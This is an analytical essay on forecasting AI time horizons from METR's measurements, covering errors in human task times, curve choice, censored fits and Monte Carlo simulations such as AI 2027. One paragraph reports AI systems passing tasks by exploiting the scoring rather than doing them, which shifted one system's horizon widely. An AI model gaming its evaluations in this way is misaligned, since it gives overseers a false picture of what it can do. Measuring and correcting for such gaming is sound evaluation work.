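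Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks with only an estimated human time. He recalled hearing that, for tasks with both an estimate and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured average. Moss's model has a single measure of variation for all tasks, so a bad estimate of human time looks like unusual difficulty. Barry modeled tasks with estimated and measured times separately, and calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed. Moss, who had used METR's data mostly unchanged, agreed that this could explain his shorter horizons. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the factor of 4.7 already includes the errors in the estimates and still implies a marginal 80% horizon only about five times shorter than the 50% one.

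### Priors and human times

Moss let Codex and Claude Code, the coding assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic, choose the priors, and thought the results looked reasonable enough. He did not test how much other priors would change the forecasts, but he expected the effect to be small because there is a lot of data. That's a good argument for the ability estimates, since each AI system attempted a couple of hundred tasks. But the bend of the trend depends on how ability changes from one system to the next, and there are few systems, all from a period of less than three years. We would learn little more about the bend from thousands of extra task results for the same systems.

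Moss also tried a fifth shape, in which the trend reaches infinity on a fixed date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, which means the results contained almost no information about when such a singularity would occur. Any forecast from this version would have repeated the prior assumption about the date.

The saturating trend may have a similar problem. Sandberg and colleagues showed that early data barely constrain the height of a ceiling, so a wide prior should leave a fair chance that the ceiling lies above a one-month horizon. Yet Moss's saturating trend almost never reaches one month. Since an exponential fits the data equally well, this result probably depends heavily on the prior for the ceiling, and forecasters shouldn't treat it as evidence of a plateau.

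Other priors could therefore move the dates in Moss's tables, perhaps by a lot for the 125-year horizon. They probably wouldn't overturn his main conclusion that curves with very different forecasts can fit the same task results.

Moss also treated the human time for each task as exactly known, because he didn't think he had access to all the individual times. This makes all his intervals too narrow, and he warns that the effect could be large and could change the horizons themselves. He suggested estimating the true human times within the model. Some of what now looks like variation in difficulty would then turn out to be error in the times, which he expects would narrow the gap between typical and marginal horizons. Korenblit has since found the individual times in METR's public data and added a step to estimate the true times.

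## Errors in the horizons beneath the trend

The human times in Moss's model and the horizons in METR's least-squares fit both contain errors. How much an error matters to a forecast depends on whether it affects every AI system equally.

If every measured horizon is too high by the same factor, the trend is too high but its slope is correct. The predicted date is then off by the same amount for every threshold, as with an error in the starting horizon. An error that grows with ability also changes the slope. If it builds up steadily from zero to s doublings over L months, horizons seem to grow by s / L more doublings per month than they do, and the predicted date is further off for more distant thresholds. If the error appears only in the last few systems, the trend bends upwards at the end, as it would if progress had sped up.

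Most of the known errors in METR's horizons are largest for the newest systems.

### What METR's intervals include

METR calculates the interval around each horizon with a bootstrap, which repeats an estimate many times on random redraws of the same data. The tasks belong to about 80 families. For one AI system, METR draws families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each chosen family in the same way, then draws attempts within each chosen task. After recalculating the family weights, it fits a new success curve and records the horizon. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

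The redraw starts with families because repeated attempts at one task are poor evidence about other tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, the AI system would pass every attempt or fail every attempt in about 60% of system-task pairs. In the data, this happened in 83% of pairs. An eighth attempt at the same task therefore adds very little information, and the width of the interval depends mostly on how many families have tasks near the system's limit. The interval often extends by a factor of two in each direction.

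METR runs the bootstrap separately for each AI system, which works for a confidence interval around a single horizon. For estimating the error in the slope, it works better to refit all the systems to each redrawn set of tasks, because the errors the systems share then largely cancel out.

The redraws always use the same kind of success curve and the recorded human times, so the intervals don't account for errors in either. Alexander Barry examined both in his March 2026 note for METR. He still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

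### A few tasks near the limit

The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the horizons of leading systems fell that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but failed all of the about six tasks of two to four hours. The logistic curve could not fit both results closely, and it gave a horizon of 59 minutes. According to shash42, one or two extra successes in this range would raise a horizon significantly, and a developer could gain them, even unintentionally, by training on similar cybersecurity and machine-learning problems.

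A METR employee replied in the comments that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve. The tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length, and the share that AI systems complete has risen at a roughly steady rate, so almost any method gives an exponential. Another commenter had re-estimated the horizons by local regression, which uses only tasks of similar length, and found wider intervals but a similar trend. These replies support the six-year trend more than they support any estimate of the doubling time over the past year.

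Barry's comparison of public and private tasks shows that a few tasks can substantially change a system's measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of long machine-learning research problems. Leaving out the public tasks changes most systems' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but it cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 never completed, which involves training a small chatbot by reinforcement learning.

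Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, which would have been an obvious explanation for the gap. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks that consist of optimising a result, so Barry suspects that the gap mainly reflects noise from the small number of tasks. In a forecast that starts from Opus 4.6, the gap amounts to 0.74 doublings, or three months at a doubling time of four months.

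### The shape of the success curve

Until the correction of 3 March 2026, METR's fit penalised steep success curves. It chose the parameters that maximised

C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve matches the passes and fails, and β is the slope. METR had meant to maximise the log-likelihood alone, and the corrected version makes C so large that the penalty has no practical effect.

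The penalty made every curve a little too flat, which raised the estimated horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones. Most of the evidence about a strong system comes from tasks it can do, and a flatter curve that still matches its success rate on those tasks falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a weak system, most of the evidence comes from tasks that are too hard, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The penalty therefore exaggerated the growth from weak to strong systems. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings. If an error of that size had built up over two years in which the measured horizon doubled six times, the doubling time would have been about 5% too short.

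Even without the penalty, the logistic curve has a similar weakness. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail even trivial ones. If a system succeeds on 90% of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the fit flattens the whole curve to give those failures a higher probability. Barry demonstrated this by changing every result for Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had only improved, and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

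He then tried 11 alternatives. One caps the chance of success at 99.5%, because people also make mistakes on trivial tasks. Another gives all AI systems the same slope. Others use thicker-tailed curves, minimize squared error so that surprising failures count for less, or smooth the success rates without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, the highest estimate of the 50% horizon is about 1.5 times the lowest, and the estimates of the 80% horizon differ by a factor of two.

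METR's logistic curve gives 50% horizons towards the high end of the range of estimates. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The curve with one slope for all systems, which best predicted results on unseen task families, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. Estimates for older systems generally change less, because the suite has plenty of tasks they can do and plenty they can't.

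### Errors in the human times

A task's recorded length can be far from the time a typical skilled person would need. Barry compared different people's times on the same task and found that about 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. For lengths that a researcher had estimated without a usable human run, the factor was four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but many long tasks have no human times.

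Errors in recorded task times bias the horizons even across many tasks. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too long, because researchers overestimated them or the workers timed were slow. A strong AI system that completes one of these tasks gets credit for a longer task than it did, which raises its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon tends to be too low because some tasks recorded as short are actually long and cause unexpected failures.

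Capping task lengths at eight hours lowers recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some remain above eight hours, so extreme overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths can't be the main reason for the high values.

Barry also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the human times, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. For each of several noise levels he created 200 data sets with extra random errors in the task lengths, refitted the horizons, and fitted the curve

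horizon with added noise / measured horizon = e^(cλ)

Here λ is the added noise as a multiple of the noise already present, and c is the parameter to estimate. Setting λ to −1 extrapolates back to data without noise, so the corrected horizon is the measured horizon multiplied by e^(−c).

The table gives the corrected 50% horizons of Opus 4.6 for four success curves. The percentages are changes from the same curve's uncorrected horizon.

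| Success curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) |
| Logistic, one slope for all systems | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) |

The four curves agree much better after the correction, but each figure is still very uncertain. Adding as much noise as Barry thinks the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. He can't rule out a true correction anywhere from zero to 60%.

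Most of the alternatives in his note are within METR's published intervals. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, and only the most pessimistic combinations in the table fall just below that. But nearly all of the corrections lower the horizon. If several are right, the true horizon is in the bottom part of the interval, and METR's central estimate is a poor starting point for a forecast.

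The timing of the error matters even more, because the SIMEX correction has no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5 and so changes only the end of the trend. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the measured horizon doubled about every 97 days. With Opus 4.6's horizon corrected to 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time is 119 days.

The next table shows how a 36% correction would change the earlier example, in which the horizon is 12 hours on 1 February 2026 and doubles every four months. In the last row, the error grew steadily over the two years before that date, so the true doubling time is 4.5 months.

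| Correction | Months to 167 hours | Months to 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 57.4 |
| All horizons 36% lower | 17.8 | 60.0 |
| Latest horizon 36% lower, with an error that grew over two years | 19.9 | 67.2 |

The same correction to the latest horizon delays the forecast date for reaching the distant threshold by less than three months if all systems share the error, and by almost ten months if the error grew with ability.

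### Equal multiples and unequal steps

Even perfectly measured horizons would not show how much better one AI system is than another. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes is one reason. To allow for such stretches, they replaced the logarithm of task length in METR's success curve with a flexible rising curve, a spline f that all AI systems share:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

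The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, and α is the system's ability. The researchers also built an item response model on the same spline. As in Moss's model, difficulty varies among tasks of the same length, but here tasks in the same family share part of their deviation from the difficulty expected for their length, and repeated attempts can be correlated.

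To test the two models, they split 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this for every group. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both models did better on all 12 than a logistic curve with one slope for all systems. That curve had beaten METR's standard version on 11 of the 12.

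Much of the improvement comes from six AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which fall in the flat stretch. Some of the new estimates are outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the three fitted curves almost coincide, so the spline is not evidence for or against the high horizon of Opus 4.6.

The flat range, where difficulty barely changes with task length, affects forecasts through the earliest points in the fit. In that range, a tiny error in estimated ability becomes a large error in the horizon. A fit that starts in 2024 begins with systems like GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about five minutes. The first points affect the line's slope as much as the last ones do, so part of the uncertainty in the recent doubling time comes from systems that are more than two years old.

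Nguyen and Fithian suggest reading horizons alongside a second chart showing each system's chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. On this chart, moving from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon makes only a small difference at every task length. They also warn that the relation between length and difficulty could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than a day. For example, if each doubling from 40 to 160 hours required half the usual gain in ability, steadily improving AI systems would cover that range in four months instead of eight.

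### Choosing the vertical axis

Gregory Lewis goes further and doubts that any vertical axis measures equal steps in AI capability. He found that the raw percentage of METR's tasks a system completes closely predicts its horizon, and that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points of score. The same progress is therefore roughly linear when plotted as a score and exponential when plotted in hours.

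Treating capability as proportional to the time horizon leads to odd conclusions. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, so that one update would count as a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the trend is exponential because the time a person needs may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, so that steady gains in an AI system's ability appear as doublings of the horizon.

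A METR author replied in the comments on *How to game the METR plot* that an assistant with twice the horizon may not feel twice as good. Its user steps in half as often, but each intervention takes longer because there is more unfamiliar work to check. This supports using hours to measure task length, but not usefulness.

Plotting ability instead of hours doesn't by itself change the date when horizons are forecast to reach 167 hours, but it changes which extrapolation looks natural. A straight line in ability is an exponential in hours, which reaches that threshold much earlier than a straight line in hours. Choosing an axis on which to draw a straight line is therefore another way to choose the functional form. A raw score is a poor axis for distant thresholds because it stops at 100% when a system completes every task in the suite.

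Lewis also offers an explanation for the 2024 kink. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single-step actions, and most of the rest need many steps. If the longer tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply, scores would start to rise faster once systems had mastered the short tasks, even if ability grew steadily. Epoch AI's index might contain the same distortion, because benchmarks released since 2024 separate AI systems about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If so, the two series would not confirm each other, because the same distortion would affect both.

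Lewis's argument is plausible but unproven, and he calls his evidence on the index far from conclusive. Nguyen and Fithian can't test it because their models give every task the same sharpness. Moss's model lets sharpness differ by task, and a kink still appeared when he added the older systems. That is only some evidence against Lewis's explanation, because the ability scale in Moss's model also depends on a logistic formula.

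### Why the newest systems matter most

In a least-squares fit, points at either end of the period have the most influence on the slope. For example, ten AI systems might be released 2.4 months apart, with horizons that double every four months. If the last horizon is measured one doubling too high, the fitted line ends 0.35 doublings too high and is 9% too steep. The same error in a system near the middle would barely change the slope. A forecast that extends the fitted line would predict a 167-hour horizon 2.5 months too early. A forecast that uses the same slope but starts from the last system's measured horizon would be five months too early.

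A curve that can bend follows the last point more closely than a straight line does. With a quadratic trend and the same ten systems, the fitted value on the last date would be 0.62 doublings too high. Superexponential fits therefore depend more than exponential ones on the latest horizons, which METR measures least well.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. The following month METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and on the same day added its notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the results can show that a system is very unlikely to have a five-hour horizon but can't distinguish well between 50 hours and 100. The upper end of the interval depends mainly on how the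 assumed success curve continues past the longest task.

The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the suite has plenty of room left if one requires 80% success instead of 50%. He is right that the 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, where METR has more data. This makes it a useful second series, especially as METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. But requiring 80% success moves the limit of the suite further away without removing the other errors. Barry's alternative success curves differed more on the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 than on the 50% one, and errors in human times probably make 80% horizons too low.

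Cheating also causes errors, which more tasks wouldn't fix. AI systems sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR searches for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, then several people review them and decide whether to change the score. In June 2026, the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR presumably got the lowest figure by counting cheating as failure and the highest by counting it as success.

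The highest figure is already above the one-month threshold of 167 hours. The lowest is 3.9 doublings below it, which would take almost 16 months at a doubling time of four months. Few choices of trend change a one-month forecast this much. Averaging the three figures would hide the disagreement, because they measure different aspects of what an AI system can do. A forecaster should choose the scoring rule that matches the threshold, apply it to every system in the trend, and report the other results separately.

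### Putting a lower bound into the fit

When a system's horizon is reported as "at least 16 hours", treating it as exactly 16 hours pulls the trend down if the true horizon is higher. Leaving the system out also biases the trend, because only the strongest systems reach the task suite's limit, and excluding them discards evidence of long horizons.

Statisticians handle such observations with censored regression. An ordinary measurement contributes the probability density of the observed horizon, given the trend. A lower bound contributes the probability that the horizon is anywhere above it. With a trend a + b × x in doublings, normally distributed scatter σ and a lower bound L, this probability is

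P(horizon ≥ L) = Φ((a + b × x − log₂ L) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. Multiplying the contributions from all systems gives the likelihood, and the best-fitting trend is the one that maximises it.

If σ is 0.6 doublings and L is 16 hours, a trend that passes through 8 hours on the release date gives the observation a probability of 5%. A trend through 16 hours gives it 50%, one through 32 hours gives it 95%, and one through 300 hours gives it almost 100%. The bound therefore counts strongly against low trends but hardly distinguishes between high ones, and the data can support little more than that.

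For Mythos Preview even this is too strict, because its interval extends down to 8.5 hours and the bound is uncertain. A better approach is to fit the trend directly to the passes and fails, as Moss did. For a system that completes nearly every task, the likelihood then falls quickly at low abilities and slowly at high ones, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a bound, but still has to assume how difficulty rises beyond the longest task.

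Adding longer tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November 2026, moves the limit further out. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The new horizons may also have large errors, because the human times for the added tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America. If the estimates for the longest tasks are too high on average, adding more such tasks won't correct the horizon.

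Correcting only the older suite would also distort the trend. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon rose from the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours in September, doubling every four months. If the starting point is the noise-corrected 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time falls to 2.9 months. The correction would therefore lower estimated growth up to Opus 4.6 but raise it afterwards, unless the forecaster corrected the new horizons in the same way.

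## Monte Carlo forecasts and what their spread contains

A Monte Carlo forecast can combine uncertainty about the latest horizon, the doubling time, the threshold and the shape of the trend in one calculation. The forecaster replaces each fixed input with a range of values. A computer picks a value from every range, calculates when the horizon will reach the threshold, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the resulting dates depends on the ranges and curves the forecaster chose.

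### A small example

Each run has five steps:

1. Draw a current horizon.
2. Draw a doubling time.
3. Draw a threshold.
4. Draw a growth type, such as exponential or superexponential, with set probabilities.
5. Calculate when that curve reaches the threshold.

The forecaster then sorts the dates from all the runs. Half of them fall before the median, and the middle 80% lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Runs that never reach the threshold go to the end of the list, so if they make up more than 10% of the total, the 80% interval has no upper limit.

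Suppose again that the horizon is 12 hours on 1 February 2026. The doubling time follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 4.1 months and an 80% interval of 3 to 5.5 months. The table gives the median number of months to each threshold, with 80% intervals in brackets. The last row mixes the growth types in the proportions Lifland used for AI 2027: 45% exponential, 45% superexponential and 10% subexponential.

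| Growth type | Months to 167 hours | Months to 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 15 (11–21) | 58 (43–79) |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 13 (10–18) | 32 (23–43) |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 18 (13–24) | 119 (88–161) |
| Mixture | 15 (11–20) | 46 (26–91) |

Nearly all the spread in the forecast for the one-month threshold comes from uncertainty in the doubling time. The exponential forecast's interval is more than nine months wide, while changing the growth type moves the median by only two months. Mixing the growth types barely changes the interval.

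For a time horizon of 125 working years, the exponential's interval is 36 months wide. Switching to a curve with shrinking doubling times moves the median 27 months earlier, and switching to one with lengthening doubling times moves it five years later. The mixture's interval is 65 months wide. Its median of 46 months is an unlikely date under either of the two main curves, because most exponential runs reach that horizon later and about 95% of the runs with shrinking doubling times reach it earlier.

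The example keeps the starting horizon fixed. Giving the starting horizon an 80% interval of 6 to 24 hours would widen the exponential's forecast interval for reaching a one-month horizon by about three months, and its interval for reaching a 125-year horizon by about one month.

### The simulation behind AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic used this procedure to forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder. They define it as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per engineer on 5% of its computing power. The simpler of their two methods extends METR's 80% horizons from April 2025. The table gives medians, with 80% intervals in brackets. All thresholds are in working time.

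| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Current 80% horizon | 15 minutes, fixed | 15 minutes, fixed |
| Threshold | 10 years (1 month – 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours – 2 years) |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5–9) | 4.5 months (2.5–9) |
| Exponential, superexponential, subexponential runs | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5–30) | 4 months (0.5–30) |
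| Lead of companies' internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25–6) | 1.2 months (0.25–6) |

Lifland's threshold is so high because he expects METR's tasks to be easier than real work in important ways, such as having clear feedback. His range for the threshold covers almost 14 doublings, which would take more than five years at the median doubling time. Much of the spread in his dates therefore reflects doubt about what a superhuman coder requires, and better measurements of current horizons would not reduce that doubt.

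Lifland's median date was August 2027, with an 80% interval of October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2033. The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", estimated when AI systems would max out RE-Bench, then added the estimated time needed to overcome other obstacles, such as large codebases and poor feedback. It gave Lifland a median of December 2028. His overall forecast, which also allowed for factors outside both methods, was 2030.

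The horizon method's simulation assumes that AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, which makes its forecasts earlier under both exponential and superexponential growth. Going from a 15-minute horizon to a 10-year one takes 16.3 doublings, which would last until May 2031 at a steady 4.5 months each. With every input at its median, however, the exponential version produces a superhuman coder in September 2028, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The superexponential version produces one in January 2027. An "exponential" run is exponential only relative to the amount of AI progress, and it accelerates in calendar time.

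### The critique and what it changed

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of this simulation. One of his main objections was to the superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic used it in 40 to 45% of the runs, but they always made each doubling 10% shorter than the last instead of drawing the percentage from a range. Lifland's 16.3 doublings would take 73 months with no shortening, 51 months with 5%, 37 months with 10% and 28 months with 15%, before counting any speed-up from AI research.

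Lifland gave the percentage a range in May 2025, and his median moved by only one month. The percentage may still be important, because a range centred near the old value will mostly widen the distribution rather than shift its median.

titotal also objected that the curve reaches infinity in 45 months whether AI systems start at 15 minutes or at 15 nanoseconds. The forecasters answered this and other objections in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). They think the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI systems already are, so a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If the horizon were 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the first doubling would take 5 months, and infinity would be 50 months away.

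This answer makes the curve more sensible, but it also means a simulation should not vary the starting horizon while holding the doubling time fixed.

titotal also ran the simulation backwards to compare it with METR's past horizons. With the speed-up from AI research included, the exponential curve fitted moderately well and the superexponential one poorly. Going back in time, the speed-up factor even fell below 1, as if AI tools had once slowed research down.

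The forecasters traced this to a bug. They had estimated that AI systems made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway between the two, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Fixing the bug alone delayed the median by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons much better and the exponential curve fit the earliest horizons worse. The reply admits that the superexponential's good fit was largely luck, because nobody had checked it before publication. The forecasters had chosen the exponential's 4.5-month doubling time partly because of recent faster growth, so they did not expect it to match horizons from several years earlier.

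Even a good fit would not have shown which curve to use for the forecast. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's horizons, and they matched the data almost equally well. The shrinking-doublings curve reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of only a few months at that date. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data. But titotal thought people should not base major decisions on a model with so little support, while the forecasters thought the alternative was to rely on intuition alone.

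They also defended superexponential growth and said they should have given it more than a 45% probability. They based this on the arguments about infinite horizons and long tasks, and agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's data is not strong evidence for it.

Several smaller objections received mixed answers:

- **The starting horizon has no range.** The forecasters thought adding one was reasonable but would make little difference. The worked example supports them for distant thresholds.
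- **The RE-Bench curve does not feed into the second method.** The forecasters had drawn the saturation date from their own ranges, which the fitted curve only informed. They accepted that their description was unclear and dropped RE-Bench from their next model.
- **The curve in AI 2027's best-known chart did not come from the simulation.** They agreed that they should have used a real run or labelled the curve more clearly. They later found a bug in that curve too.
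- **The forecast still understates uncertainty.** They accepted this "to some extent".

Another reviewer, Peter Johnson, had prompted a larger correction. The original simulation left out diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement in AI software tends to need more research than the last. Including them delayed the median by 13 months. Together, the corrections and other changes moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

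The new median was well inside the original 80% interval, so the first forecast was wide enough to allow for a correction of this size. But the 55% figure available in April 2025 was partly the result of a coding mistake and a missing assumption, and the spread was not designed to represent either.

### One parameter for the difficulty of each doubling

In December 2025, the forecasters replaced the simulation with the AI Futures Model, which includes a parameter called d, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as much AI progress as the one before. Growth is exponential if d is 1, superexponential if it is lower and subexponential if it is higher. The old simulation's 10% shortening corresponds to a d of 0.9.

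The model measures progress in effective compute, the computing power developers would need to match a system's performance using the training methods of a fixed date. Effective compute therefore rises with better methods as well as with more hardware. As a result, time horizons can grow exponentially with effective compute but faster or slower than exponentially in calendar time.

The median value of d is 0.92. At that value, the 14.3 doublings from 12 hours to 125 working years require as much progress as 8.7 doublings at today's difficulty. The table shows how far the predicted dates move when d is set to 1. The two superintelligence rows are from a LessWrong author who experimented with the model's public version. The last row is from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, who used his own settings.

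| Settings | Milestone | Superexponential (d below 1) | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, d = 0.92 | Superintelligence | July 2034 | After 2045 |
| Settings for arrival in 2027, d = 0.85 | Superintelligence | December 2027 | November 2034 |
| Kokotajlo's settings | Automated coder | 2029 | 2034 |

Little data bears on d, as Thomas Kwa noted for METR, so the value of 0.92 is largely a judgement. Lifland estimated how hard various increases in the horizon would be, then worked out what his estimates implied for d. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave about 0.93, while comparing that one-week step with the step from one year to four years gave about 0.7.

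Those answers suggest that d itself should fall as horizons grow. Lifland tried other formulas but found none that was similarly simple and matched his intuitions better. He kept a single value near 0.93 because 0.7 fitted past horizons badly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. For a 125-year threshold, however, past data don't cover the doublings at the longest horizons.

The LessWrong author also questioned whether d has to be below 1. An AI system may fail a long task because it lacks a necessary insight or because it makes a random mistake. Suppose a system has a 1% chance per hour of making a mistake it can't recover from. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then 0.99^t, which falls to 50% at 69 hours. Halving the error rate doubles that horizon, so if the error rate fell at a steady percentage rate, the horizon would grow exponentially. It would become infinite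 only if unrecoverable errors disappeared.

The reply to titotal contains a possible answer, based on a thought experiment about human programmers who work 100 times as fast as usual. If each attempt at a task has at least a 2% chance of success, and the programmers can recognise a success, 100 independent attempts would give them a more than 80% chance of completing the task. Fast AI systems could likewise make up for random mistakes by trying again. This works only if attempts fail independently and the system can check the result. Checking is much easier for some software tasks than for a year-long project with vague goals.

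Kwa tried to avoid the parameter. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes his alternative, which has eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33 and does not use time horizons. The model starts from the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient and the share of AI research tasks that AI can already automate, which Kwa puts at 25 to 50% in January 2026. That share rises along an S-curve towards 100%, never reaching it. Automation speeds up research, which makes AI software more efficient and allows more automation. The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032.

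Even without d, Kwa's dates depend on other uncertain inputs, mainly how much more capable AI systems must become to automate the next share of tasks and how quickly returns to software research diminish. His ranges for both are educated guesses. He thinks researchers could estimate the first more directly, for instance by repeatedly measuring how much AI tools speed up real work. He also thinks a test on data from before 2026 is probably infeasible, because AI systems automated very little research before 2025.

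### Why more draws do not settle the curve

Adding runs to a simulation reduces only the error from random sampling. In the worked example, 5,000 exponential runs would give the median date for 125 working years a standard error of about a week, and 500,000 runs would reduce that to less than a day. Switching to shrinking doublings would still move the median by 27 months.

Including several growth types puts some model uncertainty into the spread, but the result then depends on the probability assigned to each type. With the 45/45/10 mixture, the chance of reaching 125 working years within four years is 53%. The chance falls to 34% if the forecaster instead gives 20% to superexponential growth and 70% to exponential growth. The random error with 5,000 runs is only about 0.7 percentage points, and more runs would reduce that error but not the difference between the two forecasts.

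A Monte Carlo forecast assigns zero probability to any curve the forecaster leaves out. For example, none of the three growth types in the AI 2027 simulation has a ceiling, so no run can show horizons levelling off.

In May 2025, Lifland used 5,000 runs to measure the effect of each change, and warned that the results were not precise to within a month or two. They were precise enough to detect the 13-month effect of diminishing returns, but the difficulty was in realising that the equations needed diminishing returns at all.

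Switching to the AI Futures Model had an even larger effect. With Lifland's parameters, the new model gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive before the old simulation's median date. With every input at its median, the new model's arrival date is about five years later than that of the old superexponential version. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes two of those years to smaller speed-ups from AI research, and one each to new parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the inclusion of computing power for experiments. The forecasters report that improvements to the model changed their views more than new data did.

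Lifland and Kokotajlo try to allow for further mistakes by adjusting the model's output. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because of unknown errors in the model, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo delayed his dates by a year and widened the distribution in both directions. These adjustments are subjective, but leaving them out would mean assuming that the equations contain no further important errors.

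### Inputs that move together

Drawing each input separately assumes that the inputs are independent, which is often wrong for time horizons. When a straight line is fitted to ten evenly spaced systems, the estimates of its slope and its height on the last date have a correlation of 0.84, because an error in the latest horizons affects both.

Suppose, as before, that the 80% intervals are 6 to 24 hours for the starting horizon and 3 to 5.5 months for the doubling time. If the two are independent, the 80% interval for the time the exponential takes to reach 167 hours is about 10 to 22.5 months. If a higher starting horizon always comes with a shorter doubling time, the interval is 8.4 to 26.4 months, which is almost 50% wider even though the range of each input is the same. A simple way to preserve the correlation is to resample the AI systems or tasks, refit the line each time, and keep the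 height and slope from each fit together.

In their second method, Lifland and Jurkovic drew the delays for different obstacles with a correlation of 0.7, because they expected that if one obstacle, such as handling large codebases, turned out to be hard, the others probably would too. Independent draws would too often let long delays on some obstacles cancel out short delays on others. For six normally distributed delays with equal spreads, a correlation of 0.7 makes the standard deviation of the total about 2.1 times as large as it would be with independent draws.

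The growth type and the doubling time are also linked. A forecaster who sees the recent speed-up as the start of superexponential growth should combine that curve with a short current doubling time, while one who sees it as temporary should combine an exponential with the longer doubling time of the full record. The AI 2027 simulation left out this link by using the same range of doubling times for both curves.

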